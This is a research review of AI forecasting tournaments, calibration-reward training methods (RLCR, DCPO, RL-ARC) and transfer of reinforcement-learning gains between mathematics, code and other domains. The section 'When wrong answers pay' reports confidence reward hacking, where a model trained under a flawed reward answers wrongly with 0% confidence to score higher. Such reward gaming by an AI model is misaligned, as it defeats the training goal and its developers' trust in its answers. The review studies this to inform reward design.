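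*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead in summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the rough interval in the table. The summer result therefore rules out a human lead as large as the one in 2025, but not a modest lead for either side. Chance could also easily explain the change since spring (p = 0.784), so it is no evidence that the bots improved further.

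Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. This ranking adds up points across questions, so bots rank lower when they skip some. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, came 15th in spring after answering only 71 of the 99 questions, although its average score per question was the fifth best among the top 20 competitors.

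Combining bots into a team also improved their score. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The near-tie therefore applies to a team of the best bots, and a typical bot is still clearly worse than the professionals.

### ForecastBench's finding of parity

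ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from data such as share prices and counts of riots, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Developers can enter systems with any tools or training they like. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

The superforecasters last took part in July 2024, so they have not answered the same questions as the latest AI systems. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. It reduces the penalty for a poor forecast on a hard question and the credit for a good forecast on an easy one, and lower scores are better. The superforecasters scored 0.081, and the best model as of October 2025 scored 0.101. The researchers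 projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In a test of equal accuracy, the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. As with Metaculus, failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

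In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison because superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, while those in the 2024 round worked largely alone. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Metaculus's results partly address this objection, because the professionals there could confer and faced the same new questions as the bots, yet still had no clear lead.

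A more serious problem is that, on market questions, forecasters could see the market's price from ten days before their answers were due. In 2025, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it was mostly copying them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages the entries because it uses the price on the due date, which was more accurate than the older price forecasters saw.

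The two best entries, Cassi's and the superforecasters', beat the market's adjusted Brier score by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. Each lead would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. Dominus argues that testing the two separately is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

Dominus also shows how much seeing the market price helped ForecastBench's own test models, which had no access to news. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the comparison between them and AI is not one-sided. But on this half of the benchmark, a high score mostly reflects access to a good market price. Parity means the best AI system and the superforecasters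 improved on that price by similar, small amounts.

### The Metaculus Cup and trading profits

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete alongside people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the AI forecasting company Preseen came third in spring 2026. On August 20, partway through the summer competition, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen but cautions that these standings are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. Top human forecasters also already use AI for research, so their results aren't purely human.

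Claims about trading profits are weaker evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) repeats a founder's claim that Preseen's AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The founder of another company, FutureSearch, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but both companies sell AI forecasts and benefit from the publicity. Many people can afford to risk $35, and those who lose it rarely tell anyone. Even a real profit would not show that a system is more accurate than the market overall, as the simulated bets of the 14-billion-parameter forecaster showed.

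### What made the bots better

Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which use nearly the same short prompt but run on different language models. They typically search the news once, make five forecasts and combine them. Because little else changes, their results show how much the underlying model matters. In the first four tournaments, the best of these bots came fourth, sixth, first and second, ahead of nearly all the systems that developers had designed for the contest. Metaculus concluded that the choice of model was the biggest difference between bots in that period. Metaculus' *FutureEval* adds that better prompts alone could not raise a weaker model to the level of the leading ones.

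Scaffolds began to matter more in fall 2025. The best simple bot finished 14th of 134 that season and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. After surveying bot makers that fall, Metaculus concluded that scaffold design makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model. But newer models explain part of the change in spring. The best simple bot ran on GPT-5.1 all season, while nine of the ten highest-scoring bot makers who answered the survey used GPT-5.4.

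The leading developers' accounts also suggest that their systems rely on general models. Mantic reported in a guest post for Thinking Machines that its bot, which beat most of the professional forecasters in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, used no forecasting-specific training. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes two leading ForecastBench entries from the winter. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 its usual search and programming tools and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi combined o3 and GPT-5, two general OpenAI models, with a system for finding recent news. For market questions, it also had a model reconsider any forecast that differed greatly from the market price, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. Neither company mentioned training a model on past outcomes, though neither had to disclose everything it did.

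A rough calculation suggests that better models and scaffolds could account for most of the bots' improvement. Metaculus estimates that the leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month on a logarithmic scale like that of the head-to-head score. The midpoints of the second-quarter 2025 and spring 2026 tournaments are about nine and a half months apart, so better models would add 8 or 9 points. In fall 2025, the five best scaffolded bots running on GPT-5 beat a simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points. Together, these gains come to about 14 to 20 points, compared with the actual rise of 19.

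The calculation doesn't rule out a contribution from forecasting-specific training, because the rise is uncertain by about 9 points either way. The estimate for scaffolds may also be too high, since the five best bots probably did well partly because of luck.

Metaculus looked for other explanations in its spring 2026 survey of bot makers. Of the 33 features it tested, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with a bot's score, at 0.42, or about 18% of the variation in scores between bots. No feature had a statistically significant effect after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests.

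Some developers let a language model experiment with parts of their bot and score the results, which resembles a small self-improvement loop. This had almost no correlation with the bot's performance (0.04), and testing the bot on questions with known outcomes had a correlation of only 0.11. With about 40 bots, the survey could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either practice. The survey didn't cover training models on past outcomes, so it can't show whether that helped.

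### The case for forecasting-specific training

Levy argues that a few thousand dollars of forecasting-specific training improves a model's forecasts more than the two years of general progress from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The main evidence is the 100-question test described in the previous section. A version of the trained model also won a few hundred dollars in live Metaculus competitions. Levy accepts that it does not yet match the best systems, which combine several models with elaborate research software.

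Other experiments make the claim plausible. Future-as-Label improved its model's Brier score by 0.068, more than twice the 0.030 improvement that ForecastBench recorded over the nearly two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. But the two figures come from different questions, and the Future-as-Label model was badly calibrated initially. A leading model has less to gain from better calibration. Cassi, for example, does not adjust its models' probabilities because it finds them broadly well calibrated already.

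The best evidence from a live test comes from Foresight-v3, a small forecasting model from Lightning Rod, the company behind several of the training experiments described earlier. According to Lightning Rod (2026), the model ranked fourth on ForecastBench in July 2026, with an overall score of 67.7 against the superforecasters' 69.3, and can run on a single graphics processor. This suggests that specialized training can bring a small model close to much larger ones. But the company does not give a score for the same model without that training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training contributed.

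On the published evidence, AI forecasters rose to human level mostly through general models and the scaffolds around them, and only in small part through training on resolved predictions. Such training has brought some small and medium-sized models to about the level of the leading ones and improved others by less, but no public result shows how much it would improve a leading model. Mantic says that, as far as it knows, the models behind the most successful tournament entries were not explicitly trained in forecasting, but the developers of leading models may include forecasting questions in their training without saying so.

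Learning from checked answers may still have helped forecasting indirectly, because developers train reasoning models partly on mathematics and code. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings, and the higher setting scored better for all eight. So longer reasoning seems to help with forecasting, even in models with no known forecasting training. But newer models also have more pre-training and more recent knowledge, and we can't tell from a tournament score how much each of these contributed.

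## RLCR: rewarding a model for knowing how sure to be

A forecasting model learns to give sensible probabilities because its reward depends on them. Ordinary RLVR rewards only the final answer, so a model trained on mathematics or factual questions gains nothing by admitting doubt. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) also scores the model's stated confidence. In most tests, this brings the confidence much closer to how often the model is right and barely changes its accuracy. But RLCR can lower accuracy on hard problems, and on unfamiliar subjects the stated confidence is often still far off.

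### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Under ordinary RLVR, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get a reward of 0, while a lucky guess gets 1. Guessing therefore never scores lower than admitting ignorance, and sometimes scores higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that benchmarks also reward unwarranted guessing when they count only right answers.

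Confidence also tends to rise during training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own tokens. Its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 88% to over 98%.

Training this way doesn't always increase calibration error, because accuracy can rise too. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on factual questions, and its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37, although it reported near-certainty in almost every answer. On other subjects, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

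### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues had the model give a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward is

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. (OpenForecaster's score for news questions is the same formula.)

Suppose the model's answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right.

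| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average RLCR reward | Average RLVR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

RLVR gives the same reward either way, while RLCR gives almost twice as much for the honest 60%. As in the OpenForecaster calculation, honest confidence earns the highest average reward. For an answer with a chance p of being right, that reward is p², so it is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results, so a model can't do better by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and giving it 0% confidence.

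The theorem doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. It requires that, at any confidence level, the penalty for a right answer exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for correctness. With the Brier score, the difference is at most 1, which equals that reward. With the logarithmic score, the difference has no limit. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

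*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the theorem establishes the right incentive but does not guarantee calibration. Limited data, imperfect training or a change of subject can still leave the model miscalibrated.

### Results inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B in two experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these from two-thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Both experiments used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a step that can distort probabilities.

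| Training data and method | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
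| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Within each domain, RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy to within a percentage point and greatly reduced its calibration error. The result also held for a model other than Qwen. OLMo-2-7B, trained on HotpotQA, had an expected calibration error of 0.38 with RLVR and 0.09 with RLCR, at almost the same accuracy.

Much of this improvement comes from a general drop in confidence. On HotpotQA, RLVR's confidence had a Brier score of 0.37 and RLCR's had 0.21. A model with RLVR's accuracy could have scored 0.23 by giving every answer 63% confidence. The remaining gain required telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It rose from 0.50 with RLVR, no better than chance, to 0.69 with RLCR.

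RLCR's confidence estimates were much less reliable on other subjects. The HotpotQA model answered 12% of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.34, and 91% of a set of common-sense questions, with an ECE of 0.30. If it was consistently too confident on SimpleQA and too cautious on the common-sense test, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on the common-sense test. Its confidence seems to have reflected only some of the difference in difficulty.

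A separate checker can do nearly as well as RLCR in the training domain. The researchers trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. It reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics. On mathematics it also separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR was better calibrated on other subjects and doesn't need a second large model.

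### Weighting votes by confidence

More accurate confidence estimates can also produce better answers. Suppose a model answers a question five times. It gives one answer three times, with confidences of 20%, 30% and 40%, and another answer twice, with confidences of 80% and 90%. A majority vote picks the first answer. If each vote is weighted by its confidence, the second answer wins by 1.7 to 0.9.

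Damani and colleagues tried this with the HotpotQA model on seven tests. On average, weighting votes by the model's stated confidence was more accurate than a plain majority vote or taking the single most confident answer. It also beat weighting votes by the probability the model gave to its own text, so the stated confidence added useful information.

The researchers used these votes to answer questions, not to train the model further. Training on weighted votes might make a model less likely to learn from its own common mistakes, but that would depend on its confidence estimates being accurate. RLCR trained the model to make those estimates using questions with known answers.

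### Accuracy and calibration can conflict

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy on some harder tests. They proposed an alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), and trained Qwen3-8B with each method. In the table, "mathematics average" covers five tests, including those in the first three rows. The last row gives results on a set of programming problems.

| Test | GRPO accuracy | RLCR accuracy | DCPO accuracy | GRPO ECE | RLCR ECE | DCPO ECE |
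|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 0.105 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% | 0.515 | 0.224 | 0.188 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% | 28.3% | 0.593 | 0.134 | 0.130 |
| Mathematics average | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0% | 26.7% | 31.4% | 0.393 | 0.231 | 0.223 |

The mathematics figures for GRPO come from a model that had to state its confidence. Without that requirement, GRPO averaged 60.4%, so DCPO roughly preserved its accuracy. RLCR averaged less than a point below GRPO when both had to state their confidence, but it lost much more on AIME and LiveCodeBench. The exact size of the AIME losses is uncertain because each test has only 30 problems.

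Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a conflict between the accuracy and calibration objectives. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, training it to give more right answers also raises its average confidence, which calibration requires it to lower. This conflict is compatible with the RLCR theorem, which identifies the best final behavior but doesn't ensure that training can reach it easily.

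The size of the RLCR reward suggests another explanation. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer scores 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, whereas in RLVR it is always 1. A model that accurately reports low confidence therefore gets little reward for solving a hard problem. This could slow self-improvement, since a strong model has the most left to learn from hard problems. The small reward also fits OpenForecaster's frequent "Unknown" answers when trained on this formula alone.

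DCPO avoids this by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The confidence target combines whether the attempt was right with the fraction of attempts in its group that were right, and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that the two are weighted equally. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the target is 87.5% for a successful attempt and 37.5% for a failed one.

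DCPO penalizes the absolute gap between confidence and this target, which is not a proper scoring rule. In this example, a model that can't tell its successful attempts from its failures does best by reporting 87.5% confidence, although its true chance of success is 75%. DCPO still had slightly lower calibration error than RLCR in these tests, so the benefit of the steadier target may outweigh this flaw in practice.

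But separating the rewards doesn't always help. Damani and colleagues started with a model already trained with RLVR and applied a calibration reward only to its confidence and its written analysis of its doubts. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, versus 0.03 for RLCR, and its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. DCPO trains both parts from the start, which may explain the difference.

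### When wrong answers pay

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a reward breaks the theorem's condition. If the weight on RLCR's squared term doubles, an honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better by answering wrongly with 0% confidence. The researchers call this confidence reward hacking.

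The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after training with different rewards. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions with missing paragraphs, and DeepMath is a set of difficult math problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with the squared term doubled | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
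| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty hurt performance most on hard questions, as the formula predicts. On DeepMath, the model stopped giving right answers, sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. But on another mathematics set, doubling the penalty had almost no effect, even on the hard problems. Damani and colleagues had seen the logarithmic version collapse on an artificial guessing task but not on HotpotQA. A reward can therefore look safe on one dataset and fail on another, and Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when this happens.

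They also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, but under which a model still scores highest on average by reporting its true confidence. The trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the intended direction. A developer could use such a reward where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

### RL-ARC and confidence in the reasoning

In RLCR, the model states how likely its answer is to be right, but a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the gap between the two confidences grows. If the answer is wrong, the reward falls as the confidence in the reasoning rises.

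They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, then tested it on six mathematics sets and six sets of other questions.

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost and was better calibrated. But both had an AUROC of only 0.54 on other subjects, so their confidence was little help there in deciding which answers to trust.

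The gain may come partly from a bias toward understating confidence. RL-ARC's extra penalties mean a model does best by stating a confidence below its true chance of being right. For example, if both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, it does best to state about 48% when its true chance is 60%. This bias can improve calibration on unfamiliar subjects, where models tend to be overconfident, but would worsen it where they are already too cautious. In the researchers' own comparison, the penalty on wrong answers accounted for the improvement in ECE.

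The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound. The model learns how confident to be in its reasoning from whether the final answer was right, so it can become more confident in a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer. Lee and Lee report that the model's confidence nevertheless became a better guide to the quality of its reasoning, as graded by another language model, but they acknowledge that the grader makes mistakes.

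### Information missing from the stated confidence

A model's internal state can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out. Sarfati and colleagues looked for this information with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. They left the model unchanged and trained each probe to predict whether the model's answer would be right.

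For the 8-billion-parameter forecaster from Eternis, the probe was better calibrated than the stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model gave probabilities of around 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. But the probe and the stated confidence were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. A simple formula that lowered the model's high probabilities might have improved calibration as much, so this result doesn't show that the model contained information about which forecasts were right that its stated confidence left out.

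The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, the model AlphaBet was built on. The probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the model's stated confidence. The probe still did better after the researchers removed attempts in which the model had written a probability during its reasoning. Recalibration can't create this advantage, because it doesn't change which answers the model is more confident about.

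Calibration training doesn't necessarily bring all of this information out. Sarfati and colleagues reproduced DCPO on Qwen3-8B and tested it on competition mathematics. A probe was the best at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used the model's token probabilities. But a recalibrated version of the stated confidence gave more realistic percentages, with an ECE of 0.125 against the probe's 0.143.

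### Whether better calibration is better reasoning

As OpenForecaster's tariff forecast showed, a model can become better calibrated without learning the answer. In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, the question was who won a 2018 oceanography award. The RLVR model named the wrong person with 100% confidence, and the RLCR model named a different wrong person with 25% confidence.

The improvement in calibration comes mostly from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty. When the researchers told the trained RLCR model to skip its written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the RLVR model to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

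Judging which of its answers are likely to be wrong is a useful part of a model's reasoning. A model that learns to do this gains more than one that lowers its confidence in everything. By that standard, RLCR produced a moderate improvement on HotpotQA, and the later results on unfamiliar subjects are much weaker.

### When to abstain, search or think longer

The clearest use of calibrated confidence is deciding when not to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%. A calibrated model can apply this rule directly, and can use a different threshold when the penalty for mistakes changes. Rewarding abstention during training is less flexible. When Damani and colleagues gave a model 0.5 points for every abstention, it learned little about its confidence beyond whether it was above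 or below 50%, and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31. *CalibraRL* (2026) proposes raising the reward for abstaining on questions where the model's other attempts are unreliable.

Deciding whether to search for more information is harder. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) extends RLCR's approach to agents that use search tools, but knowing how likely an answer is to be right doesn't show whether a search would help. A model may be correctly 50% sure about a coin toss, which no document could settle, or about a question that one document would answer. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) therefore recommends estimating the value of searching separately. It also found that a confidence correction fitted before any search still worked after one or two rounds of searching, but made calibration worse by the third.

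In *Know Before You Fetch* (2026), calibrating a confidence score did not change any decision about when to look for documents across the 50 combinations of settings and signals the researchers checked. Such a system can choose its threshold by trial and error, so the score only has to rank questions usefully. Calibration matters when the rule compares a probability with a fixed penalty, as in the abstention example.

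The same problem arises in deciding when a model should think longer. Sarfati and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter Eternis forecaster answer before reasoning and measured how widely its probability was spread over different answers. Using this spread to choose which questions got full reasoning saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. The model's stated confidence was a much poorer guide because it reflected how hard a question was, not whether more reasoning would change the answer.

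## From mathematics and code to other tasks: the transfer experiments

Calibration training helped models less on unfamiliar subjects than on those they had practiced, and the same may be true of training in reasoning. Training on mathematics and code is much more useful if it also helps with law, medicine or planning.

Training a model on mathematics, code or logic puzzles often improves its performance on the other two, while gains on questions that depend on knowledge are smaller and less consistent. Studies of this transfer also contradict each other, and much of the disagreement seems to come from whether a model gives its answer in the format the test requires, which has little to do with reasoning.

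### Learning from attempts or from worked solutions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that had become good at mathematics. Some had also improved at other tasks, while others had become worse. The training method was the best predictor of whether a model had improved or become worse at other tasks. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some.

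These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems by two methods. The first was imitation of a larger model's solutions, filtered to keep only those with correct answers. The second was reinforcement learning with GRPO and an answer key.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
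|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

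The two methods did about equally well on mathematics, but reinforcement learning raised all six of the other scores, while imitation lowered four of them. In the pass@k studies, by contrast, imitation had done more than reinforcement learning to extend what small models could solve.

The gains from reinforcement learning ranged from less than 3 points in medicine to 55 in planning. Huan and colleagues summarize transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the four other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and medicine), they get about 80%. Most of this figure comes from planning, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of more than 500%. Without the planning test, the result would be about 15%. Imitation raised the planning score even more, so the original model may have known how to plan but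 failed to answer in the required form.

The researchers think reinforcement learning does less damage because the model learns from its own attempts, so its writing changes less. Their measurements of the models' output support this. After reinforcement learning, the words whose probabilities shifted most were connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the task. Their measurements of the models' internal activations are less convincing, because on tasks that need little reasoning, the two methods in the table changed the activations by almost the same amount even though their scores were very different.

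### Whether mathematics helps with programming

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) concluded instead, in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, that training on mathematics improves puzzle-solving but harms programming. They used 10,000 competition problems to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model and the "instruct" version, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The table compares their results with those of Huan and colleagues. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python exercises.

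| Study | Model | Programming test | Before | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B base | LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 40.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | HumanEval | 70.1% | 82.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | MBPP | 64.8% | 39.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | HumanEval | 82.9% | 78.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | MBPP | 62.8% | 53.6% |

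The base model gained 12 points on one set of Python exercises and lost 26 on the other. A real change in programming ability would probably have moved both scores in the same direction.

Another experiment in the same study suggests an explanation. Li and colleagues trained the base model on logic puzzles, then tested it with three templates, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The model scored 64.8% on MBPP before training. Afterward it scored 3.0% with one template, 51.8% with another and 64.4% with the third. Depending on the template, it seemed to have lost nearly all its programming ability or almost none.

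Training on narrow data can also make a model worse at other tasks. When the researchers trained the base model only on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, its HumanEval score fell from 70.1% to 23.8%. When they added the competition problems to the training data, the model scored 66.5%.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on mathematics or code mostly improved performance on the other. It compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests. Models trained only on mathematics improved by an average of 2.2 percentage points on mathematics and 4.8 on code. Those trained only on code improved by 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics.

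The averages for code-trained models are not very reliable because two of the five models, both from the Absolute Zero project, gained 25 and 30 points on code, while the other three lost about 1 point on average. But Hu and colleagues also found some transfer in a controlled experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1, on 40,000 mathematics problems, and it improved at code as well. Training on code helped less consistently with mathematics.

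The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on either a full range of mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. The model trained on mostly hard problems scored higher on the mathematics test AIME 2024 (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on the programming test HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%), where its accuracy collapsed partway through training. On LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, the two models were about equal. Choosing problems only to maximize the mathematics score may therefore reduce the gains on other tasks.

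### Questions that depend on knowledge

Practicing algebra can't teach a model the side effects of a drug, but it might help the model make better use of what it already knows. Hu and colleagues tested this in medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. The models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on these knowledge tests. In the controlled experiment, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on either mathematics or code made it significantly worse on the knowledge tests.

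Some of the scores are too low to be a fair measure of knowledge. On PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.3% before training on finance and 1.3% after. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the scoring program probably could not read the format of most of its answers. Eight of the 18 models also scored lower on the subjects they had trained on, which suggests the testing conditions didn't suit them.

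The choice of base model also affected the result. After training on mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.8 points on all other subjects combined, but Llama-3.2-3B gained a statistically significant 1.4. Hu and colleagues treat these results as alike because both models gained about 5 points more in mathematics than elsewhere. But whether a model gets better or worse at other subjects matters more to someone deciding whether to train it on mathematics.

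Huan and colleagues' larger model gained 15 points on graduate-level science and 2.6 on medicine. Many science questions require calculation as well as knowledge, so practice in mathematics could help with them directly. A larger model also has more knowledge to draw on, although Hu and colleagues did not find that larger models transferred their gains better.

When Hu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 knowledge questions, unexpectedly, it improved at mathematics but got worse on the knowledge tests. They suggest that open-ended reasoning includes the skills needed for mathematics. Another possible explanation is that almost any training of this kind makes a small model better at mathematics.

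### When transfer reveals an existing skill

The six-domain experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports that second explanation. Their dataset, Guru, covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, reading tables and simulation, which means predicting what a program will do without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on other domains, while scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly when the model was trained on those same tasks.

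Cheng and colleagues point out that pre-training includes a lot of mathematics, code and science. Reinforcement learning on almost anything may bring out skills the model already has in those subjects, just as random rewards improved some Qwen models at mathematics. Easy transfer can therefore be a sign that the model already had the skill. Improvement on a task that the model could not do before and did not practice would be better evidence of general reasoning.

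Logic puzzles probably don't provide this evidence. In the study by Li and colleagues, the base model solved 0.3% of a set of "zebra" puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. It solved 21.5% after training on competition mathematics and 31.2% after training on code. But the instruct version solved 31.5% before any of this training, so the base model probably gained mostly by learning how to give its answers.

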